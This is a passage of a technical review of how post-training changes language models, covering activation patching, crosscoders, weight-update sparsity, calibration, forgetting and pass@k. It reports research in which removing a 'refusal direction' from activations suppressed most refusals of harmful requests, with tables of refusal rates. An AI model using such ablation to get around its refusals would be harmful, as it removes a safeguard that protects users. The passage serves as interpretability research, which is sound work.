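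Du and colleagues first tested whether post-training changes where a model recalls facts. They used activation patching, scoring each layer and token position by how far a patch there moved the model's verdict on a false statement toward "TRUE". In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were high at the subject, the object and the last token. Over seven datasets, the base model's scores correlated with those of Meta's Instruct model at 0.98 or more. One dataset came from statements in post-training data, so the result also covers facts that appeared in such training.

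These correlations overstate how similar the maps are, because the team set every score in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them. The maps therefore agree automatically wherever patching has little effect. Some positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same location can also hold a different representation. Du and colleagues tested this by patching activations between the base and trained models. Base activations almost always worked in the trained model, but the trained model's activations often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that the old representations still function after training and that the trained model also developed new ones.

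Another possible explanation for the failures is that training shifts all activations slightly, as DPO did in GPT-2, so a fact keeps nearly the same representation but in a form that the base model's later layers can't use. The trained model's later layers may still be able to use the old form because they started out as the base model's. Patching in this direction doesn't always fail, however. Laubrock improved the OLMo 2 base model's answers by patching in activations from its SFT version.

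Truth directions changed little between the base and Instruct models. A probe trained on the base model classified statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as one trained on the Instruct model, with differences of −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six datasets. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's truth direction also flipped its true/false judgments about as well as steering with its own.

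Refusal directions did change. The researchers computed each one by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests. They then removed the direction from a model's activations to suppress refusals, or added it to cause them. The table shows the share of 100 requests that each model refused.

| Requests | Change to activations | SFT model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
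| Harmful | None | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful | Remove the model's own direction | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful | Remove the base model's direction | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless | None | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless | Add the model's own direction | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | Add the base model's direction | 85% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model's refusals. One reason may be that the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may represent harmfulness more than a decision to refuse. The SFT model is a partial exception, because adding the base direction made it refuse most harmless requests. The SFT and Instruct models come from different developers, so this difference between them can't be confidently attributed to preference training.

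Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons adjust how sharply a model favors its top tokens without changing their order. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the difference in confidence must have another cause, which Du and colleagues could not identify.

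### One feature dictionary for two models

All these tests require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for differences without that choice. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models by reconstructing both models' activations on the same text:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

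The activity $f_j$ of feature $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own vector $d_j$ for the feature. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

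A score of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both models, and features scoring above 0.9 are called "chat-only". Earlier researchers had suggested that chat-only features were concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many features that appeared chat-only were artifacts. The standard training loss includes a penalty, $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, to keep most features inactive. If, for example, a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each vector by 0.5, the base vector disappears and the score becomes 1 instead of the 0.8 that the true strengths would give. A second artifact arises when the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the chat model and different features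 in the base model. The team found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in the same direction.

To detect both problems, the researchers measured how well each chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. A standard crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had labeled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed this test. The researchers then trained another crosscoder that, instead of using the penalty, kept only the most active features, about 100 per token, so nothing pushed weak vectors toward zero. Most of its chat-only features passed.

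The features that remained were easy to interpret. Some responded to questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, or a requested length. Several concerned refusal, including one for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. To measure how much the features affected behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-scoring features reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half.

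About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations only at these tokens reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of what distinguishes the chat model at this layer therefore seems to depend on a few tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain.

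A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. Its reconstruction also misses a lot. Using every feature in the dictionary reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of a response but by only 59% over full responses.

Crosscoders can also miss features that only one model has. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that a crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, so it favors features that help with both. To counter this, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data where the true features were known, this recovered more of the features unique to one model but usually produced more false positives. Their tests on real models compared different model families, such as Llama and Qwen, but the same preference for shared features could hide changes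 from post-training. Crosscoders are therefore better for finding examples of change than for counting how many features are new.

### Reusing the base model's dictionary

If post-training left the features mostly intact, a sparse autoencoder trained only on the base model should also work on the chat model. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing a middle layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. On general text, the prediction loss of the Mistral 7B chat model rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's autoencoder and to 1.78 with the chat model's own. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

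The transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. It also failed on exceptionally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the start-of-text token and line breaks. The researchers left these activations out of the main comparison because errors there spread to later tokens. Training the Mistral autoencoder on 5 million more tokens fixed the failure on these activations, far fewer than the 800 million needed to train one from scratch.

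These results show that the two models process ordinary text in similar ways. They are weaker evidence about how the chat model behaves as an assistant, because most of the tests used text without chat formatting, which lacks the template tokens where many of Minder and colleagues' chat-only features were active. Kissane and colleagues also tested about 50 instructions with the Mistral chat model's answers. Both autoencoders reconstructed this text less well, though the base model's autoencoder was still nearly as good as the chat model's. An average loss can also hide a few missing features that matter only occasionally, such as those for refusals.

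### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Two models can share features but combine them differently. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traces one computation from start to finish. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and must say what one box contains. The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the components that move information between token positions. In Llama 7B, they found a circuit of 72 heads that was as accurate as the whole model when they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

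They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and replaced the rest in the same way.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The old circuit accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. In all four models, it tracked the position of the right object in the text. In the arithmetic models, fine-tuning also improved the circuit's performance. Patching the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama 7B improved its answers too, which suggests that the base model could use the stronger signals.

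Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. "Enhances" is a fair description, but most of the heads in the larger circuits were not in the original one. None of the three models had been through preference training, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF strengthens circuits in the same way. It also can't show what happens when a model learns something that no existing circuit supports, because the base model could already track objects.

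### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6–15% after SFT. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. PPO left 80.8% unchanged in a model trained on math.

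The changed weights were spread across all the layers and almost all the weight matrices. Only the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations, hardly changed.

The team then repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The average score over five tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for the full run, so the improvement did not require changing the other weights. The two models had 94% of their weights in common, but much of that overlap was guaranteed because most weights kept their starting values in both runs.

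Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%, so the penalty does not seem to be the main reason so few weights change. The training data mattered much more. Fine-tuning a model to imitate its own best samples left about 91% of its weights unchanged, even though this is a form of SFT, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left under 8% unchanged in Zephyr 7B. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from responses to which it already assigns high probability. RLHF with fresh samples always trains on such responses.

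### Changes too small to store

Developers usually store model weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, for example, the storable values are about 0.00012 apart, so a training step that moves a weight by 0.000003 usually leaves the stored value the same.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured how often this happens. In GRPO runs on five models, about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. To change the bfloat16 value of a weight $w$, an update has to exceed roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008, or 26 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. Such steps can add up because training also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy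 of the weights. The paper also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that updates are no longer sparse when the whole run uses 32-bit numbers.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 because the spacing of bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Under that tolerance, a weight near 0.0005 can move by two storable values, a change of about 1.5%, and still count as unchanged. They instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. By this test, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after SFT.

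The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance. For DeepScaleR 1.5B, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% using the older method's fixed tolerance, while Zhu and colleagues' test gives 54%. For DeepCoder 1.5B, the figures are 70% and 46%.

Low precision exaggerates the sparsity but can't fully explain the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT, since developers store SFT models in bfloat16 too. Learning rates explain part of the gap. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs lower rates than SFT to remain stable, and Zhu and colleagues found that raising the rate made most of the sparsity disappear. How many weights change therefore depends on the training settings as well as on what the model learned.

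Zhu and colleagues argue that the more important difference is where the changes occur. Reinforcement learning tended not to change the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, and it rotated those directions much less than SFT did, by only a small amount. Models trained with DPO and a related preference method showed the same pattern as those trained on verifiable rewards, so this is the most relevant weight evidence for preference training.

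Training runs that change overlapping sets of weights may still reach different solutions. Across five runs from one model, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. Yet when Wu and colleagues compared separate reinforcement learning runs from the same starting model, the weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Both results can hold if some weights, especially small ones, are easier to change visibly, while the direction of the change varies between runs. Overlap in changed weights is therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same skill.

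### Why sparse updates can change every activation

A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix, the output changes by

$$\Delta h=\Delta W\,x$$

Suppose a weight matrix is 4 by 4 and training adds 0.01 to the four entries on its diagonal. This leaves 75% of the weights unchanged, but the output changes for every nonzero input, because each output coordinate changes by 0.01 times the matching input coordinate. If training instead adds 0.01 to all 16 entries, every weight changes, but the output stays the same for inputs whose coordinates sum to zero. For other inputs, the output moves only along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1).

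The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which it can change the output. The diagonal update has rank 4, the maximum for this matrix, while the update that changes every entry has rank 1. ROME's edit to a stored fact also has rank 1, though it can alter nearly every weight in its matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference and reinforcement learning updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum rank. Almost any input to those layers will therefore produce at least a slightly different activation.

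High rank doesn't mean the changes are large or useful, however, since tiny random changes scattered over a matrix would almost always have full rank too. Researchers can't tell from the share of changed weights or the rank whether the model still represents truth or toxicity as it did before. DPO on GPT-2, for example, made the model much less toxic while hardly changing its weights. Researchers have to measure such effects in the activations.

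### How much of the change comes from SFT

People often credit RLHF with changes that were already present after SFT, most clearly in the case of refusal. The Tülu SFT model that Du and colleagues tested refused almost every harmful request before any preference training, so their test could hardly show any improvement from it. Preference training may still have changed which borderline requests a model refuses.

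*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares four training stages of OLMo 2 7B. The model read a list that paired items with tasks, then some distracting words, and had to recall the task for one item. Failures fell from 194 of 400 trials in the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model, so SFT accounts for 136 of the 146 failures that post-training removed. The accuracy of a probe for the right task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then stayed about the same. Laubrock's results also changed mostly at the SFT stage.

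SFT does not always have the largest effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model effectively chooses among, in open-ended story writing. The table gives its reduction at each stage.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Although the two models come from the same family, more of the narrowing happened during SFT in one and during DPO in the other. In a separate comparison in the same work, DPO lowered an SFT model's branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO lowered it to 2.19. Results for DPO may therefore be a reasonable guide to RLHF with PPO on this measure, but similar outputs don't imply similar changes inside the network.

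Each post-training stage also appears to affect representations differently. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how many dimensions a Tülu 3.1 model's activations effectively occupied during SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The measure changed differently in each stage, so preference training did not simply continue the changes SFT had made.

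Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed the effect of training order by training separate SFT and reinforcement learning models from the same base model on the same data. Using crosscoders, they found that most features were common to the base and trained models. SFT quickly added many specialized features, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features more gradually. But the crosscoders used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticized, so some apparently new features may be base-model features that SFT strengthened.

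Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence by intervening on features. They selected features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model than in the base model on questions that only the reinforcement learning model answered correctly. Disabling these features made the reinforcement learning model worse. Amplifying them improved the base model, so it could evidently already make some use of them. Unlike RLHF, however, the training rewarded correct answers rather than responses that people preferred.

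In an ordinary pipeline, a stage's apparent contribution depends on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths, including DPO before GRPO and GRPO before DPO. All five begin with SFT, because the models first have to learn the answer format. Any change that both SFT and preference training could produce may therefore already be present when preference training starts. If SFT already teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, preference training can add little, even if it could have taught the same behavior by itself.

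## Do the model's abilities survive?

A model that scores lower on a test after post-training may have lost the ability the test measures, or it may only have stopped using it. Changing the probabilities of a model's responses can easily make it stop using an ability, so a lost ability would be better evidence that training changed more than those probabilities.

### Unused and lost abilities

Suppose a base model translates French well, but the assistant trained from it does badly on the same test. The simplest way to check whether the ability survived is to try a better prompt. If the assistant translates well after seeing three example translations, it still had the ability, because three examples are too few to teach it French.

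Brief retraining on a harmless task, such as French translation, can also test whether an ability survives. Researchers might fine-tune the assistant on 100 sentence pairs and then test it on words that appear in none of them. They would also fine-tune a model that never learned French on the same pairs. If the assistant improves much more than that model, some of its French must have survived. If neither prompts nor retraining helps, the ability is probably lost, but this is hard to prove because someone might still find a prompt that works.

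Safety training often leaves the underlying ability in place. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4's safety measures make bad behavior harder, but not impossible, to bring out.

Probes can find information that a model's answers don't reflect. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran their recall test on a version of OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning on code. The model had to name the task paired with an item. Recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but they detected no trend in the accuracy of a probe for the right task. This suggests that the model kept the information but used it less.

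However, a probe's success doesn't show where in the network the information went unused. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a network that chooses between two answers. It always scores the first answer 0, and it scores the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't, so it always picks the first. A probe could identify the right answer every time, but so could anyone who looked at the output scores. Adding 1.5 to the second score would make every choice correct, so reweighting the outputs could have caused the failure here and could also repair it.

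Steering gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the rest of the network can use the information the probe finds. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open base model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At the last checkpoint, steering toward the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 failures, while steering in a random direction of the same size corrected 21. Steering toward the true answer corrected 241, but that is weaker evidence of what the model had encoded, because the researchers supplied the answer.

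### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks and called this drop an "alignment tax". The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic. The last column is for a version of RLHF that also trains on pretraining text.

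| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The SFT model's results on DROP clearly show an ability that was present but unused. Without examples, the model scored far below GPT-3, but with examples it scored slightly above it. Examples also halved the PPO model's deficit on DROP. They helped much less on SQuADv2 and translation, where the PPO model remained 18 and 13 points behind GPT-3, so those abilities may have been damaged.

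The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the model lost ability. The reading tests use F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a short reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". An assistant that wrote "People aged 25 to 44 were second" would be right but score only 0.60, because four of its seven words are not in the reference. Reweighting toward full sentences, which people may prefer, could therefore lower the score without affecting comprehension. Scores also did not fall on every benchmark. With examples in the prompt, the PPO model matched GPT-3 at judging whether a film review was positive and beat it at judging whether one statement follows from another.

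To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

This term rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text $z$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it fully restored the SQuADv2 score when the prompt contained examples and recovered most of the loss in translation, with little effect on labelers' preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT models normally include this term.

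A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as the pretraining term. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team used the pretrained GPT model as the reference and raised β to 100 times its usual value. The reward dropped considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other kinds of text as the pretraining term does.

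The pretraining term may have worked because training on pretraining text protected the model's abilities, taught them again or simply kept the model answering in the old format. We therefore can't tell from its success whether PPO alone had erased the abilities.

### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

*GPT-4 Technical Report* compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, so RLHF barely changed average accuracy. Scores on some exams changed considerably, however, and the average can hide losses on some exams that are offset by gains on others.

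The same report found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse on a subset of MMLU. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the most common measure, expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

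$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Reweighting alone can leave accuracy unchanged while making calibration much worse. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A a probability of 70% on each of many two-option questions, and A is correct on 70% of them. Suppose also that the reward model scores each option by its true chance of being correct, 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.1, reweighting adds 0.4/0.1 = 4 to A's log odds, which raises its probability to 99%. The model still chooses A and is right 70% of the time, but its calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.29.

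In this example, the model hasn't lost any information about its own uncertainty. Its confidence on a question would rise from 60% to 92%, still below the 99% for the others. AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, depends only on this order, so it wouldn't change. Researchers could tell inflated confidence from a lost ability to distinguish likely errors by measuring both confidence and AUROC before and after training.

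A model's stated confidence can also differ from its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which instruction-tuned models were sometimes better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words. They also cite evidence that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Some of the miscalibration may therefore come from the chat format, even if the model can still judge its uncertainty.

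It isn't clear that RLHF is mainly responsible for the loss of calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, did significant damage, while three epochs of RLHF afterwards added little. In *SuperHF* (2023), the effect on MMLU calibration depended on the starting model and the training method. RLHF slightly improved the calibration of the LLaMA base model, reducing its mean squared calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0162. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, RLHF raised the error to 0.0102, while a supervised method that also learned from human feedback lowered it to 0.0050.

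There is little public evidence about how well newer models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Predicting ordinary text

Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ words it is

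$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured perplexity on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia articles.

| Model family | 7B base model | 7B after post-training | 13B base model |
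|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 (Chat) | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 (DPO) | 8.76 |

In both families, post-training raised perplexity about three to four times as much as increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered it. The geometric mean probability assigned to the actual next word fell by 29% in Llama and 23% in OLMo. Post-training included SFT, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training.

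A model's perplexity can rise without the model losing knowledge. Suppose two words are equally common in some context, and the base model correctly gives each a probability of 50%, for a perplexity of 2. If training raises one word's probability to 90% and lowers the other's to 10%, perplexity rises to 3.3, although the model may know as much as before about how people use both words. An assistant that favors fewer continuations will generally predict human writing less well, because people still use the others.

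Sharpened probabilities could partly explain why a chat model predicts some kinds of text better than its base model and others worse. Tjuatja and Neubig used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of words that one model predicts better than another. Of the 26 groups that distinguished Llama 2 7B from its chat version, the chat model was better on 17, including conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions. The base model was better on source attributions and archival formatting. Sharpening would make words that were already likely easier to predict and less likely ones harder. But it wouldn't by itself explain why the model gets better at predicting one group of words and not another when both were equally predictable before.

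The reweighting formula also doesn't require any change on ordinary text. It describes the ideal response to each training prompt, and those prompts are mostly requests to an assistant, not the openings of web pages. If perplexity rises on web pages, the change has spread there through weights that the network uses for both kinds of text. Researchers could test how much of the increase comes from sharpening by rescaling the assistant's probabilities to make them less extreme and measuring perplexity again. Any increase that remained would have another cause.

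### Factual answers across training stages

Factual writing shows less sign of damage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct by checking the claims in their answers against evidence. The DPO model made more supported claims than the SFT model and also refused more often. Refusals alone could raise the share of claims that are supported, but not the number. The share rose further after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

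The researchers also fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model with SFT alone, using examples rewritten to fit the model's existing knowledge. The resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint, and it made about as many supported claims in total. The base model evidently already had much of the knowledge it needed for reliable answers, so the later stages may have improved reliability mostly by changing which claims the model makes, and this fits reweighting well. But these tests cover facts, and other abilities can change differently. In Laubrock's study, judgments about whether an AI wrote a text got worse, mostly during SFT.

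### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, and that models which stay close forget less than models that move further away.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT runs used the same prompts, and for math and chemistry the example answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers measured forgetting by averaging scores on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, code and following instructions. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at the same accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the benchmark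 scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply after training on math.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples. Suppose a network is shown a picture of the digit 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It gives "4" a probability of 40%, each of the other four even digits 5%, and the odd digits 40% in total. Keeping only the correct samples divides each even digit's probability by 0.6, so "4" rises to 67% and the others to 8.3% each. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-correct distribution is closer to the original. An SFT dataset might instead label every even digit "0". A network that learned this would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

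Reinforcement learning repeats this filtering many times. In each round, the network moves toward the filtered distribution and then draws new samples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the process ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one if each round fits the filtered distribution almost exactly and the possible policies have a suitable mathematical form. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally have this form. The result is closely related to reweighting, because with a right-or-wrong reward, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered distribution as β approaches zero.

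Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this. In the earlier three-answer example, gradient ascent left the rare correct answer at 3% and ended about 0.76 nats from the starting policy. The closest policy with the same accuracy is 0.64 nats away. Imitating a teacher who always gives the rare answer would move the model about 2.2 nats for the same accuracy. Training a model on its own samples can therefore keep it fairly close to where it started, though not as close as possible.

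### What predicts forgetting

To test whether distance from the original model causes forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell whether digits were odd or even, and tracked its accuracy on clothing. They measured distance as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ on the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

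Two further experiments suggest that the target distribution matters more than the algorithm. SFT on labels drawn from the closest correct distribution made the small network forget less than reinforcement learning did. Training with SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

Unlike SFT, GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so the team tested whether this produced the benefit. On the chemistry questions, a simpler algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares correct and incorrect answers from other models, behaved more like SFT. So the benefit came from training on the model's own samples.

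Changes inside the small network predicted forgetting less well. The $R^2$ was 0.52 to 0.55 for the size of the change in activations and 0.34 to 0.58 for three measures of the change in weights. It seems a network can change substantially inside without forgetting much. In the language models, though, larger internal changes went with more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared which Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as in the original model, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. They used this comparison because a drop in benchmark scores can reflect a mismatch in answer format as well as real forgetting.

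### Whether the result applies to human preferences

These experiments did not use human preferences, and the language model had already been through post-training. Training on the policy's own samples mattered most, and RLHF with a reward model does this, but ordinary DPO does not. By this reasoning, DPO should cause more forgetting than RLHF, at least when other models wrote the responses it trains on.

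The reward is a more important difference. With a right-or-wrong reward, many policies can get a perfect score, and training can stop at one near the original model. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so without a KL penalty there is no group of equally good policies that training could choose the closest from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, studying over-optimization, found that training can keep raising the score while moving further from the starting model. How much a model forgets may then depend largely on when developers stop training and how strong a KL penalty they use.

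InstructGPT's results don't fit the theory easily. PPO trained on the model's own samples, yet it lowered the SQuADv2 score with examples in the prompt by 14 points from the SFT model, while SFT had lowered it by only 4 points from GPT-3. This would fit the theory if PPO had also moved the model much further than SFT did. The KL penalty experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. A penalty 100 times stronger should have kept the model close to the original on the training prompts, but the losses remained.

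Differences in scoring could explain part of this, and Shenfeld and colleagues never tested models trained with a strong penalty. A small divergence on customer requests may also be a poor guide to changes on reading tests. A direct test would train SFT, DPO and PPO models from the same base model on the same human preference data, track the KL divergence on the prompts in that data, and give each model a few worked examples when testing its older abilities.

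## Can training reach answers the base model does not give?

If training only reweights responses, the base model should be able to give every answer the trained model gives, though perhaps much less often. Researchers can test this by sampling the base model many times on problems it usually gets wrong. If it never gives an answer that the trained model often gives, "reweighting" is a poor description of what training did.

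Testing whether training can reach answers the base model does not give requires answers that a program can check, so most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards in math, code and search. This evidence applies to RLHF only indirectly. Both methods train a model on its own scored samples, but human preferences often concern tone or helpfulness, where there is no way to verify that the base model failed.

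### Pass@k and curves that cross

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample solves a problem with probability $p$, then $k$ samples solve it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Training sharpens a model if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large $k$ stays level or falls. It expands what the model can reach if pass@k rises at large $k$ too. The table shows both outcomes for an invented test with one easy and one hard problem.

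| Model | Success per sample, easy | Success per sample, hard | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 42% | 64% | 86% |
| Sharpened | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expanded | 90% | 10% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99.9% |

The sharpened model does better than the base model when each gets up to six attempts, and worse when each gets seven or more. It is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 64 answers.

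### Evidence for sharpening

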